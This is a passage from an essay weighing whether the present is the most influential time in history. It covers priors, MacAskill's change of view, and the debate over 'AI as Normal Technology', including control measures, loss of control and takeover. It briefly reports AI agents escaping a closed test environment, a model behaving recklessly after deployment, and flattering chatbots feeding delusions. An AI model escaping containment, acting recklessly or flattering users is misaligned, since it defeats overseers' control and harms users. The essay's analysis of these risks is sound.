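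When the chance of an event per century is unknown, a standard way to estimate it is Laplace's law of succession. After n centuries without the event, the chance that it happens in the next century is 1 in n + 2. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the next century would be 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers a more cautious version of the rule, which gives 1 in 4,002.

He also thinks counting lives makes more sense than counting years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so he treats the next century as a twentieth of human history instead of a two-thousandth. On that count, the chance of a decisive event in the next century is about 5%, or 2.5% on the cautious version. Modest evidence could then raise the chance above 10%.

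MacAskill compared this to pulling a rabbit out of a hat. By the same rule, he said, the first person who ever lived should have given themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. He also imagined a world with exactly three people. The rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential, which add up to only 3/4, even though one of the three must be the most influential. The answer also depends on whether you start counting from the dawn of civilisation, the origin of our species or the origin of mammals.

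Ord also admitted that, counted in centuries, Laplace's rule gives humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of having got this far without the event, which counts against the rule. This weakens his suggestion that someone unsure which prior to use could reach a substantial probability by giving his some weight. His prior should lose much of that weight if we judge the two by how well they predicted the past 2,000 centuries.

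But Ord offered the exact rule mainly as an illustration. He would use it for events that prevent later ones, not for superlatives such as being the strongest. His main point was that the prior should fall over time. MacAskill agreed that earlier generations deserve extra weight, though less than Ord gave them.

Ord also objected that MacAskill's method proves too much, since it implies almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in next century. He compared this to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who is sure that one theory of physics is true because it implies more observers, and sees no need for an experiment. The objection is serious because whether a machine can escape human control depends on how it works and how people guard it, and we can learn very little about either from the number of people who might live in a million years.

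Carl Shulman favours early times for reasons that don't depend on a formal rule. When civilisation is small, a given amount of resources is a larger share of the total. A later civilisation could have billions of times as many people, each with correspondingly less influence. Earlier events may also have settled the outcome by then. If the chance of extinction or lock-in were one in a thousand per year, there would be a 99.995% chance of one or the other within 10,000 years.

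Shulman would spread the chance of lock-in over levels of technology more than over calendar years, because lock-in becomes more likely as people approach the technology that makes it possible. This helps explain Ord's 2,000 quiet centuries, since for nearly all of that time nobody had the means to end humanity or fix its values for good. But it doesn't single out the present, and Shulman thought that someone trying to reduce long-run risks might well have achieved more in 1960, when hardly anyone else was trying.

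MacAskill called these powerful arguments that he should have included. But he replied that a small population is an advantage only if its members can do something useful. If people couldn't predictably affect the long run until they had computers the size of solar systems, the most influential people would live in that era, however many of them there were. He also pointed out that coming early is not enough by itself, since the first person who ever lives has only twice as many lives ahead of her as the person halfway through history.

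### Is the surprise that we are influential, or that we are early?

The AI safety researcher Shlegeris (2020) argues in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* that MacAskill has misidentified what is surprising. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, a random person has only a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being among the first 100 billion. But if the future is that long, we are that early whether or not we have any influence.

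Shlegeris estimates that about a tenth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today. Living in the most influential century would therefore be only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. Anyone who thinks it too improbable that this is the most influential century should be almost as reluctant to believe that we live early in human history. They should conclude that the future will be short, or that we are living in a computer simulation.

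MacAskill avoids part of this by accepting the *self-indication assumption*, which treats the fact that you exist as evidence that many people exist. This cancels the reason to expect a short future. But if we accept that a long future lies ahead and that we are near its beginning, we have already accepted most of the improbability. The remaining question is whether early times tend to be influential, and Shlegeris thinks it reasonable to expect that they do. A single disaster could wipe out a small population on one planet, but not settlements too far apart to ever affect one another. And if people ever develop technology that removes the danger of extinction, they must do so before something kills them. One commenter replied that later times have advantages too, such as greater knowledge, and could not tell which effect was stronger.

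Shlegeris also found a strange consequence in the original version of MacAskill's post, which gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. If every century carried the same risk of ending civilisation, that risk would have to be about one in a billion. Shlegeris would instead start from present risks and use them to estimate the chance of long-term survival, because we know more about present dangers than about the next trillion years. If nuclear weapons alone carry a risk of 0.1% per century, and later centuries are no safer, humanity probably won't last anywhere near a trillion years. He accepts that MacAskill's revised article avoids the problem.

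The same prior counts against saving money for later generations, the strategy that MacAskill wanted people to take more seriously. If savings can grow for many centuries, early investors can do far more good than almost anyone who comes later, which would make us astonishingly important as investors. So the argument that we are too ordinary to be decisive is not a reason to expect exceptional results from saving.

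MacAskill had raised the simulation idea in 2019. People in the far future might run many simulations of the decisive period in their history, so someone who seems to live at the hinge might be in a simulation, where their choices would not affect the real future. Shulman replied with a made-up example in which each real person at the hinge could influence 10⁶⁰ future lives, and later people simulated that person's life 10⁵⁰ times. The effects of the simulated lives would still be trivial compared with the real person's influence, so someone unsure which they were would do best to act as if their choices were real.

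### One planet, few people and growth that cannot last

Our time is unusual in some ways that nobody disputes. Everyone lives on one planet, so one disaster could reach them all. A given resource is a much larger share of the total than it would be in an interstellar civilisation. Almost anyone can contact almost anyone else instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star would take about four years and one across the galaxy would take 100,000. MacAskill thinks these facts should move us a long way from his tiny prior.

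But they may remain true for a very long time. MacAskill thinks people could well stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and then within the solar system for considerably longer. People spread across the solar system could still influence the rest of civilisation fairly easily, since light takes only about an hour to cross the asteroid belt. Living on a single planet is also less dangerous than Parfit's example of an asteroid suggests. MacAskill puts the chance of a collision at about one in 100 million per year, and says astronomers have already found every near-Earth asteroid more than ten kilometres wide.

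The speed of economic growth is more distinctive. The world economy was growing by about 3.5% a year when MacAskill wrote. As Karnofsky's example of the galaxy's atoms shows, even 2% a year can't last for 10,000 years. MacAskill calculates that it would produce about 10¹⁹ of today's world economies per atom. So fast growth can only take up a small part of a long history. It also comes with fast invention, which makes it more likely that people will soon discover whichever technology is decisive.

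MacAskill considers this the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential. If you think there is at least a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, you should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the same 10,000 years as us. That makes the astronomically small priors look far too low. But 10,000 years is 100 centuries, so spreading the 10% evenly among them would give each century only 0.1%.

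Economic growth and life on a single planet are evidence that the next few millennia are unusually influential. But people in 2300 may live under the same conditions, so these facts don't show that we have more influence than they will. MacAskill adds that rapid change can even reduce longtermists' influence by making long-term plans less reliable.

This argument's weakness is that it treats the centuries as alike. In Cold Takes' *Most important century*, Karnofsky notes that growth has sped up before, and says that another acceleration in line with the historical pattern could, within this century, bring humanity to the limits of what is possible. AI might cause such an acceleration. If it did, inventions that would otherwise take the next few millennia would arrive within decades, and this century should get much more than a hundredth of the probability. So the general facts narrow the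 likely period to a few thousand years, and narrowing it further depends on the evidence about AI.

MacAskill's own estimate suggests that this is possible. In 2019 he put the chance that we live at the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range "very made-up and very unstable". He had started from a prior of 1 in 100,000 and let informal considerations, such as fast growth and our living on a single planet, raise it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. That makes it hard for him to deny that informal arguments about AI could carry similar weight. Reaching 10% would take a further Bayes factor of 11 from 1%, or 111 from 0.1%. Evidence that strong is a lot to require, but it is possible, provided we don't count fast growth again, since his estimate already includes it.

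### How much evidence would be enough?

Someone deciding whether to act now or save for later needs only MacAskill's restricted comparison with people of the next thousand years. In *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, Ben Snodin supposes that those thousand years contain one 20-year period in which it is best to spend. The chance that we are in it is then 1 in 50. He thinks this is low enough to make us sceptical, but not overwhelmingly so.

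MacAskill accepts that this comparison is more relevant to action. But he thinks it is harder to show that we have more influence than people in the next few centuries than that they have more influence than people in later millennia. He also objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's picture of superintelligence implies that we are at the most influential time *ever*. Anyone who finds that too hard to believe has to reject the picture, and might then act differently. Snodin suggests that a lock-in that lasted a very long time but eventually ended needn't make us the most influential people ever, because it would leave something for later people to decide.

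The table shows how much the starting probability matters. Its last column gives the Bayes factor needed to raise each starting probability to 1 in 10.

| Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| You are among the million most influential of a trillion trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in 10¹⁸ | about 10¹⁷ |
| You are among the million most influential of 100 trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
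| You are among the million most influential people to come, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last (Mogensen) | at least 1 in 77,000 | at most 8,600 |
| Now is the best 20-year period to spend in the next thousand years (Snodin) | 1 in 50 | 5.4 |
| A once-only decisive event happens in the next century (Ord's cautious version) | 1 in 40 | 4.3 |

These are different claims, so the smaller factors don't refute MacAskill. Ord's decisive event, for example, could happen even if no one alive could change how it goes. But the claims that matter most for decisions today are much less improbable than the claim that we are the most influential people in a galactic civilisation, and strong evidence about AI could make them likely.

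### How MacAskill changed his mind

By 2025 MacAskill had moved most of his work to preparing for advanced AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked him about his earlier scepticism, and he explained it as a choice between two ways of reasoning. Taking the *outside view* means treating our time as one among many and expecting broad trends to continue. Technological progress had been fairly steady for a century, so the outside view gave little reason to expect a sudden leap. Taking the *inside view* means examining how a particular thing works and following the consequences, even if they break the broader trend.

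Since writing the post, he had been informally checking which approach made better predictions, and he thought the inside view had consistently worked better for certain people he knew. In early 2020, those who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see it would change the world. He said such reasoning had also worked for the arrival of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. Some of these people had invested based on their predictions and done far better than the market.

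The evidence about AI had also changed. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had documented rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. MacAskill now took seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive within three to five years and that an intelligence explosion would soon follow.

His informal check is only moderate evidence. He wished he had done it more formally, and it is easy to remember the predictions that came true. He also acknowledged that superforecasters do not share many of his new views. His examples are forecasts that people could test within months or years, whereas nobody can soon test whether the effects of AI will last for a million years. His experience is a better reason to trust forecasts of what AI will be able to do than claims about how this century ranks against all later ones.

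In that part of the interview, MacAskill gave no new probability for the hinge claim and did not say that his calculation was wrong. He called the next five or ten years special, which is a weaker claim than calling them the most influential ever. He later estimated that about two-thirds of the variance in the future's value will remain after 2100, which would also allow a later century to matter more.

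## Is AI one technology among many?

MacAskill came to trust the inside view of AI, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reason from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world as earlier general-purpose technologies did, over decades and through the choices of the people and institutions that use it. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described AI as transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution".

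*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes AI today, predicts its foreseeable future and advises on how to treat it. The essay calls its prediction a median outcome, so it allows that events could turn out differently. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reduces the thesis to the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, and that many steps lie between the two. If this claim is right, premise 2 of the argument from AI is doubtful, because models could improve very suddenly without a sudden change in the world.

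### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from discovery to social change into four stages, which electricity also went through. Narayanan describes the stages and their speed limits in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Electromagnetism, alternating current | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
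| Products | Motors and lighting | Code editors with AI built in | Reliable products are much harder to make than impressive demonstrations |
| Early use | Factory owners replace a steam engine with a motor | People make simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be costly |
| Adaptation | Owners redesign the whole factory | Products tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and customs change slowly |

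Edison's company opened its first central power station in 1882. For nearly 40 years afterwards, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through a long shaft and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work. They also had to hire and train people differently and give workers more freedom, and each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

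AI has similar delays. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and may now be neglecting alternatives to the transformer. At the product stage, a high exam score can overstate how useful a model is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but practicing law involves more than answering exam questions. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but crashes can kill people, so engineers could expand that practice only gradually, and the process took more than two decades.

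Errors also slow early use. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a program to warn doctors of sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

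Adaptation takes longest because it often needs many people to agree. Air traffic controllers still work with technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously be better at the job within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades. Narayanan suspects that a job is more than a bundle of tasks, so a machine can do many of the tasks without replacing the person.

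### Power rather than intelligence

Writers on superintelligence often place mice, chimpanzees, humans and machines on one scale of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think this scale makes little sense, and that people should ask about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today can alter the planet's climate, which their distant ancestors could not do with much the same brains, because people now have more knowledge and better tools. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. Narayanan made the same argument on The Ezra Klein Show in October 2026, in an episode called *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

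Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think a capable machine is dangerous only if it also gains power, and that people can prevent this. Most of those who expect superintelligence doubt that people can, so they try to make sure that a powerful machine would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the machine's power. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what it needs for its task, making its actions reversible, installing automatic cut-offs, and having simpler, more reliable programs check its work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control, just as factory workers went from making things by hand to supervising machines.

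Their argument depends heavily on treating a person and an AI as one unit. They make an exception for chess, where people are too slow to add anything to the machine's play, and they think few other tasks are like it. But machines can outperform people for reasons other than speed. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold became far better than scientists with earlier tools at predicting the shapes of proteins, a task with no time pressure. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry that had been open since 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. A mathematician working with that model would have been just as successful, but the model might have supplied all the ideas. A person who contributes nothing to the result may also be unable to tell when something has gone wrong.

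This is also why they are less worried than others about AI that improves itself. An AI system could redesign its own software, but that would not give it a hospital's records, permission to test a drug on people, or the unwritten knowledge inside a company. In 2025 they said they did not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove outside limits like these.

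Some external limits on AI are firmer than others. Drug trials stay slow however capable the AI is, but a password or a closed test environment works only if nobody finds a way around it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment in 2026. People can also remove limits. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, firms that skip the approval will tend to outcompete those that don't.

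They expect market forces to prevent the worst of this, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. The self-driving car industry supports this view. Waymo, the most cautious of the leading companies, is also the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also offer a counterexample, social media. It is clear whose car was in a crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does and what causes it. As a result, companies suffered little for neglecting safety, and regulators were slow to act. This suggests that the market protects the public best against harms that appear quickly and are easy to trace, which would not be true of a gradual loss of human influence.

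### Resilience or prevention

Governments can try to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it, or they can prepare to withstand the harm it does. Narayanan and Kapoor call these approaches nonproliferation and resilience, and they strongly prefer resilience. Resilience includes better security for hospitals and power grids, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They expect restrictions on AI models to fail because the methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. Restrictions would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect everyone who depended on it.

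In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed that AI's effect on the economy looked normal. Growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and even some jobs that seemed easy to automate were growing. But he thought AI's risks were abnormal, because AI gains abilities that even its developers did not expect, and that these risks justified extraordinary action by governments.

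The Knight institute also published the reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, two weeks later. It defines an extraordinary measure as one that restricts people because of harm that has not happened yet, burdens companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The US government took such measures against encryption software in the 1990s. It restricted exports of the software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

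Security researchers have also had "superhuman" tools for years, such as fuzzers, which find flaws in software by feeding it far more odd inputs than a human could. Anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The same essay warns that AI may still give attackers the advantage for a while, and grants that restricting access might help in the short run. But freely available models are only months behind the best, so restrictions can delay access by only months.

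This is a strong case for resilience against most cyberattacks, because a hospital can recover from one. It is weaker for the disasters that matter most to longtermists, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines, because people could not recover from them. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that some of their proposals, including encouraging freely available models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing those proposals cautiously and being ready to change course. That is sensible if the warning signs come early, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

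They answer that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more observations ruled out an impact. Nuclear war is different because it depends on choices people have yet to make.

AI seems closer to nuclear war than to an asteroid, because how much harm it does will depend on which systems companies build, how they train them and what they let them do. There is therefore no fixed answer for researchers to discover. Even if there were, not knowing it yet would be no reason to ignore the risk, just as astronomers did not ignore the asteroid when the chance of impact was 2%.

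They also argue that an AI system that took its instructions too literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with something important. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would not stay in use. But Anthropic did not learn how recklessly Mythos 5 could behave until the model was in use.

### Do the critics talk past them?

The best-known reply came in 2025 from the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed self-improvement, because he thinks the whole disagreement depends on it. He also rejected their view that human forecasters are already close to the best possible. He wrote that evolution on the African savanna did not select people for accurate forecasts, so "there is no particular reason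 to think humans achieved this".

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he "mostly talks past us". Their claim was never about biology. People forecast better than their ancestors because they have polls, data and training, and will do better still with AI. They also think forecasting is unlike chess, because a huge amount of computation adds little. A trained team with simple tools can already forecast almost as accurately as possible, and the remaining error is chance. The *AI 2027* team wanted them to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, but they declined because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other side's assumptions.

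They have a point about biology, but they and Alexander really do disagree about self-improvement. Alexander thinks a sufficiently capable AI would overcome the outside limits, and they think it would not. Saying that the two sides have different worldviews doesn't help decide which is right. They also describe their thesis as a very weak claim, almost a tautology. Few people would deny that a technology has to be used before it has effects, but showing that those effects will take decades requires much more.

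A later critic, the blogger theahura (2026), argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the disagreement comes down to whether AI can eventually do everything people can do. If a company can pay people to record themselves doing a task and then train a model on the recordings, it is hard to name a task that AI will never be able to do, including managing other AI systems. That would seriously weaken the prediction that people will work as AI's supervisors. But it does not settle how long the change will take. Someone could think AI will be able to do every job by 2035 and still expect courts and hospitals to need another 30 years to reorganise.

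A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, questions the word "normal". When machines replaced muscle, people moved to mental work. If machines now do much of the mental work too, as Narayanan seems to expect, then even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor might partly agree, since they predict a near-total change in what work is. They call this normal because such a change has happened before.

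Other critics think both sides already make too much of AI. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians in November that people are taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable", and that it is even boring. Audrey Watters (2026), speaking to educators in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objected to the word "normal" itself, pointing out that it has a rhetorical effect. It can make a technology seem like something people have to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor do intend the word partly as advice to shape AI through regulation and public investment, but a school that buys AI software because it is "normal" may never try to shape it.

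### How the predictions have done

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The forecasting prediction may soon fail. By about May 2026, language models were ahead of the median member of the public and roughly 20% behind superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the trend continued, the models would catch up with superforecasters in mid-2027. But the Institute's questions range well beyond geopolitics, and catching up would not refute the prediction. AI would have to pull clearly ahead of both individuals and teams, and stay ahead. If it caught up and then stopped improving, that would support the idea that AI and superforecasters had both reached the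 limit set by chance.

Evidence on persuasion is less direct. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues arranged online debates in which people argued with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64% of the time, excluding ties. But the human debaters were ordinary members of the public, and participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this complaint about an earlier test, in which people could lose no more than a £20 bonus, by giving it to charity. A fair test would compare AI with skilled salespeople or fraudsters, but would be hard to run ethically.

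Chatbots can harm people. Narayanan and Kapoor list "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a flattering chatbot seem to feed a person's delusions, among the effects that surprised most observers. This does not show that AI is more persuasive than a trained human, but a chatbot could still do more harm than any human manipulator because it can talk to millions of people at once.

### Is AI spreading slowly?

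In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI was about 25% more productive. At that rate, even using AI for a quarter of all working hours would have raised productivity by only about 6%. However, these figures predate the models of 2026, which can do far more in an hour.

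Newer evidence from programming fits the four stages well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity rose by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. So far, the extra code has brought users far less than a proportionate benefit.

Other evidence shows that models are quickly getting better at useful work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

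This weakens one of the speed limits Narayanan and Kapoor relied on most, the difficulty of turning an impressive model into reliable work, though it doesn't contradict them, since they said that capabilities might improve rapidly. The remaining limits are mostly about people. A client who gets acceptable work 41% of the time still has to check every project and have more than half of them redone. At 95%, many clients would stop checking, so a steady rise in reliability could lead to a rather sudden rise in use.

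Slow adoption also matters less for AI research than for the rest of the economy. AI companies build the tools, know how to use them, and need no regulator's approval to use them on their own code. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that using these tools has already sped up the company's progress. For AI to improve itself, only a handful of companies have to adopt it. Hospitals and courts could take 30 years to adopt AI without slowing that process, although the delay would postpone many of AI's effects on everyone else.

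Narayanan and Kapoor now pay more attention to this possibility. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement makes future effects look very different from past ones. He also said that he wasn't very worried about it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. They say they take self-improvement seriously but still expect the pace of human and organisational change to matter more than progress in capabilities.

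Their own tests give their doubts some support. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research and write papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is improving much faster at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones, which would explain why it can prove theorems and still write poor papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. They also acknowledge evidence against their doubts. When Google announced in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods without getting stuck.

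If reviewers began to accept the agents' papers, a single test of this kind could remove one of the best remaining reasons to doubt self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor would still have their argument about the outside world, but their case would depend much more on it.

### Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens

Parfit and Sagan both thought their own time was decisive, and neither cited AI as a reason. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, another technology could still make the period decisive. The obvious candidates are nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

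| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate of existential risk over a century | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10 |
| Main obstacle to misuse | Getting enriched uranium or plutonium | Getting materials, equipment and practical skill | Getting computing power, or a copy of a finished model |
| Could it speed up other inventions? | No | No | Yes |
| Could it run a government or an army? | No | No | Possibly |

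Nuclear weapons show that a technology can transform world politics without spreading through the economy. The United States destroyed two cities less than seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission, without waiting for firms to reorganise. The comparison between AI and electricity leaves out this possibility, which is a serious gap. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay, and they accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow adoption. The speed limits they describe therefore apply far more to AI's benefits and its effects on jobs than to its use as a weapon.

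They think civilian AI is more like nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race to build unsafe power stations, because an accident would mostly harm the country that had it. That comparison works for a self-driving car or a faulty medical program, but less well for software that can copy itself or attack computers abroad, because the harm would not stay in the country where the mistake happened.

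AI is also harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Governments have managed to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, with great effort, because enriched uranium is hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor see no similar bottleneck for AI, and use this to argue against trying to restrict it. But the lack of a bottleneck also makes AI more dangerous in one respect, because more people will be able to misuse it.

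However, nuclear weapons can't invent anything or run a country, though they could help to end civilisation or deter an invasion. The United States did not gain permanent control of the world when it was the only country that had them, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. A country with a similar lead in AI might be able to use the AI to increase its lead, which is why people who worry about lock-in rarely worry that nuclear weapons alone would cause it.

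Engineered pathogens are a stronger rival to AI as a danger to human survival. A virus spreads by itself, and a small group might be able to make one. But pathogens, like bombs, could not make a good future permanent, and they would affect the very long run mainly by ending humanity. They are also not fully separate from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because terrorists could use both, and the best defences, such as controls on dangerous materials, are the same in any case. That is a reasonable view for a government choosing defences, but if AI let thousands of people make a weapon that only a few experts could make before, AI would be a major cause of the danger.

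Without AI, the case that this is the decisive period would be weaker. Ord's other dangers would remain, but there would be much less reason to expect them to end soon, so Thorstad's objection would be harder to answer.

### Could a normal technology still be decisive?

The steam engine was a normal technology by any standard. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712 to pump water out of mines, and James Watt patented an improved version in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added very little to British productivity growth before 1830 and made its largest contribution after 1850. Steam needed railways, factories and new laws to have that effect, much as electricity later needed redesigned buildings. Yet steam helped start the growth that led to nuclear weapons and computers, and it arguably shaped the modern world more than any ruler.

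A slow technology can therefore be extremely important, but it is less clear whether steam was decisive in the sense that matters here. If Newcomen and Watt had never lived, other people would probably have built good engines within a few decades. Nobody in 1769 could have known which choices about steam would make life better in 2100. In MacAskill's terms, the early age of steam was eventful and perhaps pivotal, but people at the time had little influence.

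People today know more about what could go wrong with AI than Watt's generation knew about steam. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to worsen inequality, concentrate power, weaken the free press and help authoritarian governments watch their citizens. They think that if AI is a normal technology, these dangers matter much more than a machine takeover, though they doubt that any of them threatens humanity's survival. But harm can be permanent without killing anyone. If governments spent 40 years replacing soldiers and officials with obedient machines, every step could pass through all four stages at an ordinary pace and still leave citizens with no way to remove their rulers.

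Karnofsky's claim could also be true even if AI spreads slowly. Suppose AI takes forty years to show up fully in productivity, as electricity did, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That would be 2062, with 38 years of the century left. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to go on improving, but they think it is as futile to describe the world after that point as it would have been to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. So they give no reason to think that humans will still be the main force in world events in 2100.

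Their evidence counts most against the idea that the next five or ten years will decide everything. Outside AI research and computer security, there is little sign so far that organisations can change that quickly. If the effects arrive over several decades, the small number of companies that build AI will make fewer of the important decisions. More will fall to the legislators, judges and managers who determine how people use it, many of whom are still at school.

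## Can people now steer the outcome, and would later people do better?

People in a decisive period may make the choices that settle humanity's future, but if they can't tell which actions help, they have little influence over the outcome and may do no better than chance. Whether to act now or leave resources to later people therefore depends partly on who would choose better. MacAskill gives an example in which the right use of a resource produces one unit of good and the wrong use produces none. If you have a 60% chance of choosing correctly and your successor has an 80% chance, passing the resource on raises the expected good from 0.6 to 0.8 units, so it is the better choice as long as less than 0.2 units are lost in doing so.

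### Has influence grown with knowledge?

MacAskill thinks history suggests that our successors would choose better. In what he calls the inductive argument, he reasons that people's ability to do good has grown as they have learned more, and that knowledge will probably keep growing, so later people will probably have more influence than we do.

He compares us with an educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. That person did not know that an asteroid or a supervolcano might end humanity, and could have done nothing about either. They also held the moral views of their time, and might have spent a fortune making the world worse. We would rather they had passed the money on to us.

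The comparison is less clear over shorter periods, but MacAskill thinks it still holds. By 1970 people could already have known that AI might be dangerous, but they could have done little about it. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Population ethics, which asks how to value bringing more people into existence, became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. Today's donors also have gaps in their knowledge. For example, nobody knows how large a disaster civilisation could recover from. Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage and hoped it would progress. MacAskill shares that hope but points out that it fits badly with Parfit's claim about the hinge, because wiser successors could use resources better than we can.

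Shulman, however, suggests that someone could have achieved more in 1960, when hardly anyone else was working on long-run risks. A donor who knows less may still do more good if nobody has yet taken the best opportunities.

Mogensen thinks the evidence for the trend is weak. MacAskill compares various past dates with the present but says little about whether people in 1920 had more influence than people in 1820, so his evidence fits a single peak today about as well as a steady rise. The argument from this trend also implies that we have more influence than anyone before us, the sort of claim that MacAskill's argument from base rates gives us reason to distrust.

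More knowledge also helps people only if they can still affect the outcome. If AI settles the long-run future in 2050, historians in 2200 may understand what went wrong but be unable to change it. So even if the inductive argument is sound, it supports waiting only until shortly before the important choices disappear.

### What would two centuries of saving buy?

Savings can grow while people learn more. A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years (1.05²⁰⁰). If its return is one percentage point higher than the growth rate of the world economy, its share of that economy rises about sevenfold over that period. A delay of two centuries would also use up only a tiny part of a future that lasts for millions of years. For these reasons, MacAskill treats saving as the default for longtermists, which only unusually good present opportunities could outweigh.

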